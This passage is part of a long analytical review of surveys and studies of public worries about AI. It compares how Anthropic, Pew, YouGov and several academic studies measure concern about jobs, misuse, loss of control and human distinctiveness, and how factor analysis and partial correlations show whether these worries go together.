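People in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and Latin America raised fewer worries of most kinds, and focused more on reliability and jobs than on meaning or existential risk. In sub-Saharan Africa 18% had no worries, compared with 8% in North America. Anthropic suggests that job displacement feels abstract where AI has not yet reached people's daily work, and that Claude users in these regions may be unusually keen early adopters.

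### Labels that combine or divide worries

The "autonomy and agency" category includes concerns other than losing control of AI, so its total isn't a count of people with that fear. Its definition gives three examples: AI making decisions without oversight, humans becoming passive, and forced adoption of AI. Someone worried about unsupervised decisions may fear machines that nobody can stop. But someone who is becoming passive could still close the app, and an office worker whose boss insists on AI is objecting to the boss's decision. The quote Anthropic uses to illustrate the category also doesn't describe AI disobeying anyone. In it, a Japanese student felt that Claude was the one "drawing the line" and that even this remark wasn't the student's own opinion.

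The 21.9% of interviewees with the autonomy label therefore cannot be counted towards either the loss-of-control worry or the distinctiveness worry, and which worry is more common depends on where they are assigned. The closest label to the loss-of-control worry is existential risk (6.7%), and the closest to the distinctiveness worry is meaning and creativity (11.7%). If every autonomy answer was about runaway machines, 28.6% of interviewees had the loss-of-control worry and 11.7% had the distinctiveness worry. If every autonomy answer was about human passivity, the shares were 6.7% and 33.6%. These totals assume that nobody received more than one of the three labels.

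The classifier divided worries about misuse among several labels. Malicious use ranks eighth of the 13, but misinformation and surveillance are also largely about people turning AI against others. If no interviewee received more than one of these three labels, 39.7% worried about misuse, which would rank it first. If the three labels overlapped as much as possible, the share was only 13.6%. The malicious use label also covers autonomous weapons, which people can fear because of who fires them or because they fire without human control.

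The same transcripts can produce different figures for a single worry. In the list of worries, 26.7% mentioned unreliability, but in a separate analysis the classifier looked for it anywhere in the interview and found it in 37%. For jobs, the figure is 22.3% in the list and 18% in the separate analysis, because the list's label also covers inequality and wages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) puts the share worried about economic displacement at one fifth.

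The problem is not unique to Anthropic. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), which analyses users' posts, groups different concerns under "autonomy and sense of control". The category includes a person who feared dying young and was "genuinely terrified" after following experts' warnings about AI, as well as users who wanted a company to delete their data and asked whether "embarrassing chats ever disappear".

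Researchers who sort people's answers into themes can separate worries they have grouped together, if they notice. In *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), a study of teenagers, the researchers first put control over personal data and uncertainty about deepfakes in one theme, then split it in two. Their final theme about the future still combines job displacement, environmental costs and declining human control. The study has clearer evidence on human distinctiveness. When the teenagers argued about AI and creativity, they cared less about whether the results looked or sounded good than about what makes creative work meaningful, legitimate and fair.

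### Income and dignity in the worry about jobs

The survey by Jacobs suggested that a guaranteed income would address only part of the worry about jobs. The translator whose rates have halved would be glad of the money, but she might still mind that her clients no longer cared whether a person had done the work. That part of her worry is about dignity and overlaps with the worry about human distinctiveness.

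In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation, studied worries about AI's effect on jobs by surveying about 2,000 people in each of the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland and holding focus groups. Its report, *On the Razor's Edge*, found that AI made a third of people hopeful about the future and a third fearful, with the rest in between. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

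The same paper argues that the worry about jobs concerns "personal value and dignity" as well as salary. It notes that focus group participants often talked about respect and replaceability, and that people worried about their prospects even though US unemployment was only 4.2%, which suggests that they cared about the quality of jobs and not just the number. The unemployment argument is weak because people who expect AI to take their job in five years can fear for their income while unemployment is still low.

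The focus groups are better evidence, but Trippenbach and colleagues do not count how many participants talked about respect and how many about money. The two remarks they quote on AI and the economy are both about money. A participant from Florida said that "somebody has to be the have-nots for there to be the haves", and one from Illinois complained of rich people who see only "dollar signs". The paper places these remarks in a "wider narrative of loss of control", which here seems to mean having no say in the economy. It also recommends, based partly on a test of messages, that campaigners talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. The researchers therefore have some interest in finding that people are deeply worried about jobs.

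The survey offers firmer evidence that people worry about income, because concern about jobs was greater among people with lower incomes. Students worried too, and 60% expected to struggle to find work in a world with AI. Futurion (2026), a Swedish think tank that worked with Seismic on a follow-up, found that Swedes were even more likely than people in the five countries to expect AI to worsen unemployment. People who become unemployed can lose both income and dignity, so this answer doesn't show which loss they fear.

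Before the large study, Anthropic's AI interviewer spoke for 10 to 15 minutes each with 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 creative professionals (Anthropic, 2025). The general workers mostly wanted to hand over routine tasks and keep the ones that defined their professional identity. A pastor hoped AI would take on the administration and leave more time for people, and an educator always created lesson plans without it. Someone who cared only about income would have no reason to protect particular tasks if the pay stayed the same. But employers often pay for the tasks that define a job, so the educator may have been protecting both income and professional identity.

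In these interviews, 55% of the general workers were anxious about AI's impact on their future, while 41% felt secure and believed that human skills are irreplaceable. For the secure group, that belief was also a reason to expect a salary. If AI proved them wrong, they would have grounds to worry about both human distinctiveness and their income. A trucking dispatcher was already looking for things that humans offer and machines cannot automate, but did not expect them to be needed in the long run.

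People can also lose standing by using AI themselves, even when they lose no income. In the study of general workers, 69% mentioned a social stigma attached to using AI at work, and a fact-checker kept quiet about using it after a colleague said they hated AI. In the smaller study by Ghosh and colleagues, office and healthcare workers similarly expected others to give AI the credit for their work.

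The creative professionals talked about both lost work and human distinctiveness. A voice actor said that some sectors of the trade had "essentially died", and a creative director admitted no longer hiring a photographer who used to charge $2,000 a day. A fiction writer predicted that an AI novel might be technically brilliant but would lack the nuances "that only a human can weave". All 125 wanted to remain in control of their creative work, though many conceded that AI sometimes made the decisions, and one artist put the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas. They meant control over authorship, so a coder who only searched for the word "control" would have wrongly counted all of them as afraid of losing control of AI.

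Most of the scientists did not fear for their jobs. One microbiologist said some steps in growing a bacterial strain depended on seeing exact shades of colour, which people seldom write down. Others said they could not yet trust AI with the core of their research. Their confidence was based on what AI could do in 2025. Anthropic has since announced that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

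Anthropic recruited all 1,250 participants through crowdwork platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay, and the participants knew that an AI was interviewing them. Both may have made them more positive about AI than other workers. They may also have described their own behaviour inaccurately. About 65% said that AI mainly helped them with tasks and 35% that it mainly did tasks for them, but in Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, the split was 47% to 49%. The company suggests several reasons for the difference, including that people see their use of AI as more collaborative than it is. People who are attached to their own skills have a motive to see it that way.

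In the larger set of interviews, job worries that concern dignity fall under more than one category. Under jobs and economy, Anthropic quotes an American who said that cars once replaced horses and that people now "are afraid that they're the horses". Under meaning and creativity, it quotes a Colombian who "used to be recognized as an excellent writer in Spanish" and now asks why anyone would bother. Both are talking about being replaceable, so neither category's share (22.3% and 11.7%) measures how many people feel that way.

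Those interviews also suggest that worry about jobs follows people's actual exposure to AI. Anthropic calculated what share of each occupation's tasks people already do with Claude. For every ten-point increase in that share, the proportion of workers who felt AI threatened their role rose by 1.3 points. The quarter of workers with the most exposure mentioned the threat three times as often as the quarter with the least. People whom AI had slowed down were also more worried than those whose speed had barely changed. Some of those slowed down were writers and fine artists who found AI too rigid for their own work but still feared that its spread would leave them with less work. An artist can lose customers to a poor imitation, so this worry does not depend on machines matching human talent.

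### Reasons that Americans gave Pew

Unlike the interview studies, Pew Research Center (2025) used a random sample. It also asked for reasons in people's own words. In June 2025 it asked 5,023 US adults to rate the risks of AI for society, and 57% called them high or very high. It then asked 1,515 of those people for their main reason. Coders sorted the answers, and a single answer could receive several codes.

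The most common reason (27%) was that AI erodes human abilities and connections. Most of these people, 22% of the whole group, wrote that AI makes us dependent, lazy or less likely to think. Only 3% wrote that it makes us less human, and 1% that it hurts creativity. How common the worry about human distinctiveness is depends on how one interprets the 22%. A woman in her thirties quoted by Pew Research Center called overcoming hardship "essential to forming our character", which is a view about what makes a good human life. But someone who writes that pupils will stop doing their own homework may have no opinion about what makes humans special.

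Another 17% gave reasons to do with human control of AI, which the coders divided into "AI taking over" (9%) and "no control over AI" (8%). The report illustrates the category with a man in his sixties who expected society to be "too slow to regulate and control AI", which is a complaint about governments. The "AI taking over" answers are therefore closer to the fear of losing control of AI. They came from 9% of the 57% of adults who rated the risks as high, or about 5% of the public. Even "taking over" is ambiguous, because a teacher in the same survey wrote that AI was slowly taking over "human traits" such as curiosity and creativity, and the report quotes her as an example of eroded abilities.

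Misuse such as scams and hacking was a reason for 11%, and job loss for 9%. A further 16% gave no answer.

The reasons people volunteer also depend on the question. Pew Research Center asked 421 people who rated the benefits of AI as low to explain why. The erosion of human abilities was again the most common reason, at 32%, but only 7% mentioned human control. An AI that people cannot control might still be very useful, so losing control is a better reason to call AI's risks high than to call its benefits low, while eroded abilities can be a reason for either.

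### What comes to mind and what people would agree with

When people answer in their own words, they mention what comes to mind, and they may have many other worries. In a hypothetical survey, 60% of people have one worry but only a sixth of them mention it, while 20% have another and two-thirds of them mention it. The less common worry would appear in about 13% of answers and the more common one in 10%.

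In a Pew Research Center survey, hardly anyone volunteered that AI hurts creativity. But when Pew asked half of its sample to imagine a painting they really liked, 49% said they would like it less if they found out that AI had made it, and 48% said it would not change their view. For a song, the figures were 38% and 58%. Some may have objected to AI in general, or to companies that train it on artists' work without paying. Still, many people seem to care whether a human made something but don't list this among the dangers of AI.

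The gap is wider for loss of control. About 5% of adults volunteered that AI might take over, while 73% told Quinnipiac a year later that they were concerned AI could threaten human survival. News and wording account for some of the difference, but most of it probably arises because people agree with concerns they would not raise themselves. Pew's question about reasons did not mention takeover, so the people who wrote about it did not get the idea from the pollster.

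### British adults speaking to an AI interviewer

YouGov carried out a similar interview study in the UK, and no AI developer chose its questions. Between 15 and 30 April 2026, an AI interviewer asked 1,263 adults up to 12 questions each, starting with what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. Software sorted the conversations into 14 themes. The most common was the usefulness of AI for everyday tasks, which 53% brought up. The table compares the results with those from Anthropic and Pew.

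| Subject | Anthropic, Claude users | Pew, US adults who rate the risks as high | YouGov, UK adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 22.3% | 9% | 31% |
| Misuse | 13.0% | 11% | 32% |
| Loss of control or catastrophe | 6.7% | 17% | 26% |
| Meaning or creative work | 11.7% | 3% less human, 1% creativity | 10% |

The levels are not comparable, because Pew's respondents typed a reason into a box, while YouGov's could mention a subject at any point in a long conversation. YouGov's themes also count people who raised a subject with any attitude, including hope. Jobs still came up more often than meaning or creative work in all three columns, though for Pew this holds only if the people who wrote about laziness and dependence are left out. Whether jobs or misuse came up more often varies by study.

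Catastrophe came up far more often in the YouGov interviews than in Anthropic's. YouGov asked people what they would tell the heads of AI companies, which invites them to think about society, whereas Anthropic's interviewer asked about threats to a personal vision. YouGov's theme is also broader, covering weapons and military use as well as loss of human control, so some of the people counted under it were worried about misuse. Some interviewees raised several worries at once. One man, whom YouGov quotes under misuse, described criminals faking a child's voice to alarm a parent, then added that he was "also concerned about the potential loss of control".

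YouGov warns that its interviewees are not nationally representative, because they chose to chat with an AI interviewer. People who dislike AI enough to avoid chatbots would have been the least likely to take part, and they may have the strongest views about what should stay human.

Creative work was the least common theme, but YouGov's software rated the conversations about it as the most engaged (7.9 out of 10) and the most negative (2.5 out of 10). The theme covers pay, consent and ownership as well as the place of human creativity. The man YouGov quotes on it was angry that AI companies take work without permission or payment from writers and artists who are "barely scraping by". His complaint doesn't depend on the quality of what the AI produces.

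## How far the worries go together

If half the public worries about jobs and half worries about losing control of AI, the two halves could be the same people or entirely different people. If they are the same people, both worries may reflect a single unease about AI that affects their answers to any question about it. The percentages alone can't show which is true, so researchers have to compare each person's answers to different questions. When there are many questions, they usually use factor analysis.

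### From correlations to factors

In the invented group of five people, worry about jobs and worry about losing control correlated at 0.8. Adding each person's two scores gives 3 for Ana, 3 for Ben, 7 for Carla, 7 for David and 10 for Eva. Subtracting the second score from the first gives -1, 1, -1, 1 and 0, which vary much less. The squared distances from the average add up to 36 for the sums and 4 for the differences, so 90% of the variation is in how worried people are overall and 10% is in which worry is bigger.

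With more questions, a computer finds the weighted sum of answers that captures the most variation, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains, and so on. Each sum is a dimension, and its eigenvalue is the amount of variation it captures. Each question contributes one unit of variation, so 16 questions have 16 units. Strictly speaking, this is principal component analysis. Factor analysis in the narrow sense first sets aside the variation that each question shares with no other, but the two methods usually give similar results.

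Researchers name each dimension themselves, based on which questions weigh most heavily on it, so "general concern" is their interpretation of a pattern in the numbers.

### Sixteen concerns in one study

Travis M., in *What concerns people about AI?*, describes a study that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. The site asked 403 people in the US, recruited through an online platform, to rate 16 possible concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The concerns appeared one at a time in random order. They included deepfakes, scams, job losses, autonomous weapons, superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans at everything) and the possibility that AI systems suffer.

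All 120 pairs of concerns correlated positively, with an average of 0.48, and one dimension accounted for about 50% of the variation. Travis M. treats these as two separate tests that both point to an overall level of concern, but they are nearly the same result, because the size of the main dimension can be predicted from the average correlation. If all 16 answers correlate at exactly 0.48 and each has a variance of 1, the variance of their sum is 16 for the answers themselves plus 0.48 for each of the 240 ordered pairs, or 131.2. Dividing by 16 puts the sum on the same scale as a single question and gives the main dimension a variance of 8.2, which is 51% of the total of 16. Each of the other 15 dimensions has a variance of 0.52.

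Other surveys get similar numbers. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked Americans how worried they were about eight possible outcomes of AI, on a seven-point scale, and reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87 for the eight questions. Alpha measures how consistently a set of questions ranks people. It depends on the number of questions (k) and their average correlation (r) through the formula kr / (1 + (k - 1)r), so this alpha implies an average correlation of about 0.46.

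If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.48 means that about two-thirds of people who worry more than average about one danger also worry more than average about another, compared with half if the two worries were unrelated. The other third worry less than average about the second danger, so a person's worry about jobs is a poor guide to whether they fear autonomous weapons.

General concern in this sample was fairly high. Three-quarters of participants averaged more than 2, the point labelled "somewhat concerned", and the median was 2.63. Women and people who called themselves spiritual were slightly more concerned, but 12 demographic traits together explained only 8% of the differences in concern. How much people thought they knew about AI made no measurable difference.

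### Spirituality, conservatism and longer descriptions

Spirituality correlated with concern about autonomous weapons (0.25), relationships with AI (0.21), superintelligence (0.20) and AI suffering (0.16). Religiosity correlated with only two of these, relationships (0.19) and suffering (0.16). Spiritual people might worry especially about machines intruding on the human sphere, since relationships with AI and superintelligence both touch on that.

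Most of this pattern could arise if spiritual people worried a little more about everything. All the traits together explained 8% of the variation in average concern, so spirituality can't correlate with average concern at more than about 0.28, the square root of 0.08. A typical item correlates with the average at about 0.7, so general concern could produce correlations of up to 0.2 between spirituality and individual items, close to what the study found. The published list also leaves out correlations weaker than 0.15, so a concern missing from it may have fallen just below that cutoff.

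The results for conservatism are better evidence of a specific worry. More conservative participants were less concerned about AI-driven inequality (-0.22) and about bias and discrimination (-0.16), but none of the political measures predicted overall concern. General concern therefore can't explain these two links. More likely, people brought their existing views on inequality and discrimination to the questions about AI.

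In an experiment within the study, about half the participants saw only a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the others also read a longer description with examples, such as scammers cloning a child's voice. Average concern was 0.14 points higher on the 0 to 4 scale among those who read the longer description, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Travis M. suggests that people may already have had stable views, or been so concerned that details added little.

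With about 200 people in each group, the experiment could only have detected a fairly large effect. Judging from the spread of the scores, the margin of error is nearly 0.2 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to about 0.3. Both groups read at least a definition, so the experiment tested whether extra detail adds to concern. People who had never heard of a danger might still become worried when they first learn about it.

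None of the study's 16 items is about whether AI makes humans less special. Some related items touch on this worry, but most of them combine it with other concerns. The plagiarism item is about AI copying human work without permission or credit, which a photographer could resent without thinking that photography is uniquely human. The relationships item mentions emotional manipulation and dependence as well as the erosion of human connection.

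The two items closest to the loss-of-control worry may also mix the two worries. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" covers people's loss of agency, and the examples in its longer description are advertising software and the algorithms that choose videos. The item on superintelligence describes an AI that surpasses human abilities and gains the power to shape civilisation. Some people could be troubled by its abilities and others by its power. A high correlation between any two of these items would therefore be weak evidence that the two worries go together.

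### Nine dimensions in a Turkish study

Uğur and Dursun (2025) reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*. Between July and October 2024, they asked 1,151 adults to rate 63 statements, mostly adapted from existing questionnaires, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers fell into nine dimensions. One was "cybernetic revolt fear", with statements such as "AI may one day act against human control". Anxiety about job replacement and "technoparanoia", which covers surveillance, control and misuse, were each separate dimensions. Two of the nine, confidence with technology and openness to learning about AI, aren't worries.

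The dimensions were separate but not independent. These are the correlations that Uğur and Dursun report between them.

| Pair of dimensions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| General anxiety about AI, openness to learning about AI | 0.61 |
| General anxiety about AI, belief that people overlook AI's social risks | 0.60 |
| General anxiety about AI, technoparanoia | 0.46 |
| Technoparanoia, confidence with technology | 0.46 |
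| Job anxiety, fear of machine revolt | 0.42 |
| Technoparanoia, avoidance of new technology | 0.37 |
| Belief that people overlook AI's social risks, openness to learning | 0.36 |
| Discomfort with AI agents, openness to learning | 0.06 |

The correlation of 0.42 between job anxiety and fear of revolt is close to the average of 0.48 in the American study. By the same bell-curve reasoning, more than a third of people would be above average on one of these fears and below average on the other. The two studies thus had similar correlations but opposite headline findings, "one dominant factor" and "nine dimensions".

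The largest of the nine factors accounts for only 13% of the variation, compared with 50% in the American study, but this doesn't necessarily show a further disagreement, because Uğur and Dursun rotated their factors. Rotation redistributes the variation so that each factor lines up with one cluster of questions, and it divides whatever the clusters have in common among the factors. A general factor can therefore be present in the data without appearing in the rotated table.

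The results call for caution because the respondents were recruited through mailing lists, social media and public institutions in one country, so they don't represent the population. The article also gives a figure for one test that fits 20 questions, not 63, and has a placeholder where the full table of correlations should be. The strongest correlation is odd too, since people who are anxious about AI would not normally be more open to learning about it.

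### How one concern and several worries can both be real

Whether a study finds one dimension or many depends heavily on how many questions it asks about each worry. Suppose a questionnaire has three questions about jobs and three about machine revolt, and that questions on the same subject correlate at 0.8 and questions on different subjects at 0.4. The first dimension has a size of 1 + 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.4 = 3.8, or 63% of the total of 6, and all six questions weigh on it equally. The second has a size of 1 + 2 × 0.8 - 3 × 0.4 = 1.4 and contrasts the job questions with the revolt questions. The remaining four have a size of 0.2 each.

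Now suppose the questionnaire has only one question on each subject. The two dimensions then have sizes of 1.4 and 0.6. Researchers commonly keep only dimensions larger than 1, because a smaller one accounts for less variation than a single question. They would therefore report one general concern and discard the second dimension as noise, even though the respondents' opinions haven't changed. Clearer Thinking's study also had one question per concern, whereas Uğur and Dursun asked at least three about each subject.

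A bifactor model gives every survey question a weight on one general dimension and a second weight on a narrower one. In *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025) confirmed such a model for how dangerous people find robots, with an overall sense of danger and four narrower parts: feelings, physical vulnerability, ominousness and cognitive readiness. Similarly, someone can be more alarmed about AI overall than their neighbours are and still worry much more about their job than about anything else.

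*Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism* found that university music students' worries about AI went together but could still be told apart. It used a Chinese version of the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, a 21-question survey that Uğur and Dursun also drew on. The alpha for the whole scale was 0.952, which implies an average correlation of 0.49 between questions, practically the same as in Clearer Thinking's study. Yet a model with four dimensions, covering anxiety about learning to use AI, job replacement, social risks and human-like AI, also fitted the students' answers acceptably.

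Dimensions aren't always worth separating just because a model that separates them fits better. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) analysed answers from 7,903 people in nine countries to six questions on support for military AI. A model that separated lethal from non-lethal uses fitted significantly better than a model with one dimension, but in a sample that large, a test can detect a difference too small to matter. The estimated correlation between the two dimensions was 0.96, so a person who was keener than most on one kind of use was very likely to be keener than most on the other. People's plain average scores, which contain random error, correlated at 0.77. The correlation of 0.42 between job anxiety and fear of revolt in the Turkish study is well below both figures, so separating those two fears is much more meaningful.

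### Types of people

Researchers can also study whether worries go together by sorting people instead of questions. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, did this with the answers of 5,255 US adults to a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024. Their method, latent class analysis, assumes that the population consists of a few hidden types and that within each type the answers to different questions are unrelated. It then looks for the types that best reproduce the answers.

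Six of the nine questions were about specific concerns: biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, reduced human connection and job loss. The other three asked whether people were excited or concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions and whether regulation had gone far enough.

| Type | Share of adults | Typical answer on the six concerns |
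|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned about all six |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned about all six |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned about all six |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Spread out, many with little concern |

The four types look like parts of one scale from calm to alarmed. If worries about AI came in distinct packages, the analysis should have found, say, a group that was extremely worried about jobs but relaxed about impersonation, and it found no such group. Rafe and colleagues disagree and call the types qualitatively distinct groups that differ in the make-up of their concerns as well as the intensity. The best support for their reading comes from a question that wasn't used to sort people into types, on whether AI or humans drive better. Moderate Skeptics were the most negative about AI driving, although the Extreme Alarm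 group was far more concerned about AI in general. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to distrust, which was common among the skeptics.

The division into four types is partly a choice. The fit kept improving up to seven types, the most tested, and a five-type version was rejected mainly because its smallest group would have been 1.5% of the sample. The method assumes that answers to different questions are unrelated within each type, but 26 of the 36 pairs of questions remained linked.

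Even in the most alarmed group, the chance of an "extremely concerned" answer was 94% for impersonation and misuse of personal information but 74% for job loss. The survey had no question about losing control of AI. Its closest question to human distinctiveness was about human connection, and concern about that was linked most strongly to concern about job loss, though only by a small margin.

### What the shared part consists of

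When all worries correlate, the obvious explanation is that people have a real attitude towards AI, favourable or unfavourable, that affects everything they think about it. The same correlations would also appear if some people tended to choose high answers or agree with whatever they read, or if questions with similar wording attracted similar answers.

Some people tend to choose high numbers and others low ones, whatever the question, and this habit alone can create sizeable correlations. If it accounts for a fifth of the variation in every answer, any two questions will correlate at 0.2, even questions about unrelated dangers. Clearer Thinking's study can't rule this out, because all 16 items used the same scale and a high number always meant more concern. The result on longer descriptions doesn't rule it out either, since extra text wouldn't change the answers of people who answer from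 habit.

Two correlations in the Turkish data may reflect a habit of agreeing with most statements. Suspicion that others misuse AI correlated at 0.46 with confidence in one's own technical skill, and general anxiety correlated at 0.61 with openness to learning. Uğur and Dursun instead suggest that anxious people are more alert to AI's consequences and want to understand it. But when their regression held the other worries constant, people more open to learning tended to be less anxious.

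The openness result may have another explanation. Uğur and Dursun adapted the eight openness statements from the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, whose learning questions originally measured anxiety. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* quotes one of them as "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious". If the adapted statements stayed close to the originals, a correlation with general anxiety would be unsurprising. However, people agreed with the learning statements more than with any others (4.03 out of 5 on average), which would be strange if the statements expressed anxiety.

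The survey that Rafe and colleagues analysed is a better check because it also asked about dangers unrelated to AI. People in the Extreme Alarm group rated speeding, drunk driving, phone use at the wheel and three other road hazards as worse problems in their community than the other groups did. Their ratings differed from the AI Ambivalent group's by 0.16 to 0.26 points on a three-point scale. Rafe and colleagues explain this with a theory that people's world views shape their sense of danger in every field. A habit of choosing the strongest answer would produce the same pattern. Either way, some of what appears to be general concern about AI isn't about AI, but the Extreme Alarm and AI Ambivalent groups differ much less on road hazards than on AI.

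Similar wording clearly matters for some questions. The three statements about machine revolt have an alpha of 0.958, which implies that they correlate at about 0.88, so they are close to being one question asked three times. The six statements on jobs correlate at only about 0.42 on average. *Development of the Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale* (Giger, Piçarra and colleagues, 2024) started with six statements, including that a robot will never be considered a human being and that it will always be a mechanical imitation of one. Answers to these two were linked more closely than a single underlying belief could explain, and the researchers dropped the first.

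Similar wording can't explain a general factor as broad as the one Clearer Thinking found. Inequality and job loss overlap, as do scams and misinformation, but plagiarism and autonomous weapons share almost no words or ideas apart from AI. All 120 correlations met a significance level that, with 403 people, requires a correlation of about 0.15 or more.

Pew's question on whether people are more excited or more concerned about AI also gives some evidence of a real attitude, because it has no intensity scale on which someone could habitually pick high numbers. Answers to it were still linked to all six specific concerns, at 0.20 to 0.27 on Cramér's V, a measure of association for categories that runs from 0 to 1. The six concerns were linked to each other at 0.33 to 0.45. The difference can't all be attributed to format, because the questions also differed in content and V isn't strictly comparable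 between questions with different numbers of answers.

A real attitude toward AI probably produces much of the overlap between the two worries, with answering habits and question wording inflating it. No survey has measured how much each contributes. A questionnaire could do so by including reversed statements, such as "People will always be able to switch AI systems off", and by asking on the same scale about unrelated risks such as house fires or food poisoning. People who worry about AI should reject the reversed statement, while people who agree with everything would accept it.

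### Testing for a link beyond general concern

Two worries can correlate simply because both rise with general concern about AI. Suppose 200 people say whether they worry about human distinctiveness and whether they worry about losing control of AI, and half of them are very concerned about AI in general.

| Group | Distinctiveness worry | Loss-of-control worry | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people with high general concern | 80 | 80 | 64 |
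| 100 people with low general concern | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| All 200 | 100 | 100 | 68 |

The two worries tend to occur together, but once general concern is known, one gives no further information about the other. Of the 100 people with the distinctiveness worry, 68 also fear losing control, compared with 32 of the 100 without it. Within the high-concern group, however, 80% fear losing control whether they have the distinctiveness worry (64 of 80) or not (16 of 20). In the low-concern group, the figure is 20% either way.

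The result would be different if 76 people in the high-concern group had both worries. Of the 80 with the distinctiveness worry, 95% would then also fear losing control, compared with 4 of the other 20 (20%). General concern alone would not explain that link. Perhaps some people think that humans have no claim to be in charge if they aren't special.

When people answer on a scale instead of yes or no, researchers use a partial correlation, which removes the part of the correlation between two worries that a third variable would produce. If each worry correlates with general concern at 0.7, general concern alone would produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 between them. Researchers subtract 0.49 from the observed correlation, then divide by 1 - 0.49 to put the result back on the usual scale from -1 to 1.

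| Correlation between the two worries | Correlation beyond general concern |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.30 | -0.37 |

In the last row, the two worries correlate positively across the public, but among people who are equally concerned overall, those who worry more about one tend to worry less about the other. With an average correlation of 0.48 between worries, any particular pair could fit any of the three rows.

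The measure of general concern must come from questions other than those about the two worries, since an average that includes them will correlate with them automatically. It also has to be accurate. If a fifth of its variation were random error, each worry would correlate with it at about 0.63 instead of 0.7, and the middle row would show a correlation of 0.16 where there should be none. A weak correlation that remains after accounting for general concern is therefore little evidence of a direct link between the two worries.

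In Portuguese research, Giger and colleagues measured the belief that even a very sophisticated robot will never have human emotions, language, consciousness or morality. In one of their studies, with 187 people, those who held this belief more strongly had more negative attitudes to robots with human traits (a correlation of 0.50) and to interacting with robots (0.34). The two attitudes correlated with each other at 0.69. A calculation from these published figures shows that the belief still correlates with negative attitudes to robots with human traits, at 0.39, when attitudes to interaction are held fixed. When attitudes to robots with human traits are held fixed, the belief's correlation with negative attitudes to interaction disappears.

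In this sample, people who believed in human uniqueness tended to object to machines that resemble people, but had no further objection to dealing with robots. This supports the idea that worry about human distinctiveness is more than a general dislike of robots. But the participants were mostly young and recruited one another through email and social media, and the scale measures belief rather than worry. Someone who is certain that robots will never be conscious may be calm for that reason, while someone who doubts it may worry.

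*Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate*, a Polish study, comes closer to measuring the two worries side by side because it included both a sense of human uniqueness and fear of AI agents. People with a stronger sense of uniqueness were less willing to work with generative AI, but the link was weak, and the study concludes that emotional reactions to AI matter more. Fear of an AI agent at work could mean embarrassment or unease, though, rather than fear of machines that people can't stop.

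Most of the other datasets have one half of the pair and lack the other.

| Source | Closest to the distinctiveness worry | Closest to the loss-of-control worry |
|---|---|---|
| Travis M. | Relationships with AI, plagiarism | Superintelligence, ceding control |
| Uğur and Dursun | None | AI acting against human control |
| Rafe and colleagues | Reduced human connection | None |
| *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism* | Fear of human-like AI | None |
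| Giger and colleagues | Belief that robots can't be human | None |

Laboratory researchers also have difficulty separating the two worries. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) acknowledges that its measures of perceived harm and of support for bans combine realistic threats, such as those to jobs and human existence, with symbolic threats to human uniqueness and values. It adds that distinguishing the two kinds of threat may be critical.

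YouGov's spring survey could give a rough answer without new interviews, because its 15 dangers included both diminished human creativity and less human oversight in decision-making. About 470 people should have rated both, along with eight other dangers that could be used to measure general concern. Neither item measures its worry exactly, but their partial correlation would show whether people who worry about human creativity are especially likely to worry about human oversight, or just worry about AI more than others do.

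## Experiments that make machines seem more human or more independent

A survey can show that two worries go together, but it takes an experiment to show what triggers either of them. Researchers describe a machine one way to a random half of the participants and another way to the rest, so any difference in the answers must come from the description or from chance. If a more humanlike machine made people worry more about human distinctiveness but no more about losing control, the two worries would have partly different causes, however closely they correlate across the public.

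### Identity threat and realistic threat

Many of these experiments rely on intergroup threat theory, which the psychologists Walter Stephan and Cookie White Stephan developed to explain hostility between groups of people. Gray, Yam and colleagues describe the theory's two kinds of threat in *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*. A realistic threat, such as seizing a minority's land, endangers a group's survival, safety, wealth or political power. A symbolic threat, such as banning a minority's religious dress, endangers a group's identity or values. Researchers who study machines often call this second kind identity threat.

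With AI, humanity is the threatened group and machines are the rival group. The four worries fit the two kinds of threat only roughly.

| Worry | Closest kind of threat | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | Identity | People can think machines are becoming more like humans without minding |
| Job | Realistic for income, identity for standing | Threat questionnaires count job loss as realistic |
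| Loss of control | Realistic, because it concerns safety and power | Some researchers count lost human autonomy as a threat to identity |
| Misuse | Realistic in its effects | The danger comes from other people, who are not the rival group |

Job loss and loss of control both count mainly as realistic threats, so a study that separates identity threat from realistic threat still can't distinguish worry about jobs from worry about control. Researchers also disagree about how to classify loss of control. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* classes threats to human existence as realistic and threats to human autonomy as symbolic. Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026), in *When the Source Is Artificial*, put autonomy under identity threat in one passage and realistic threat in another.

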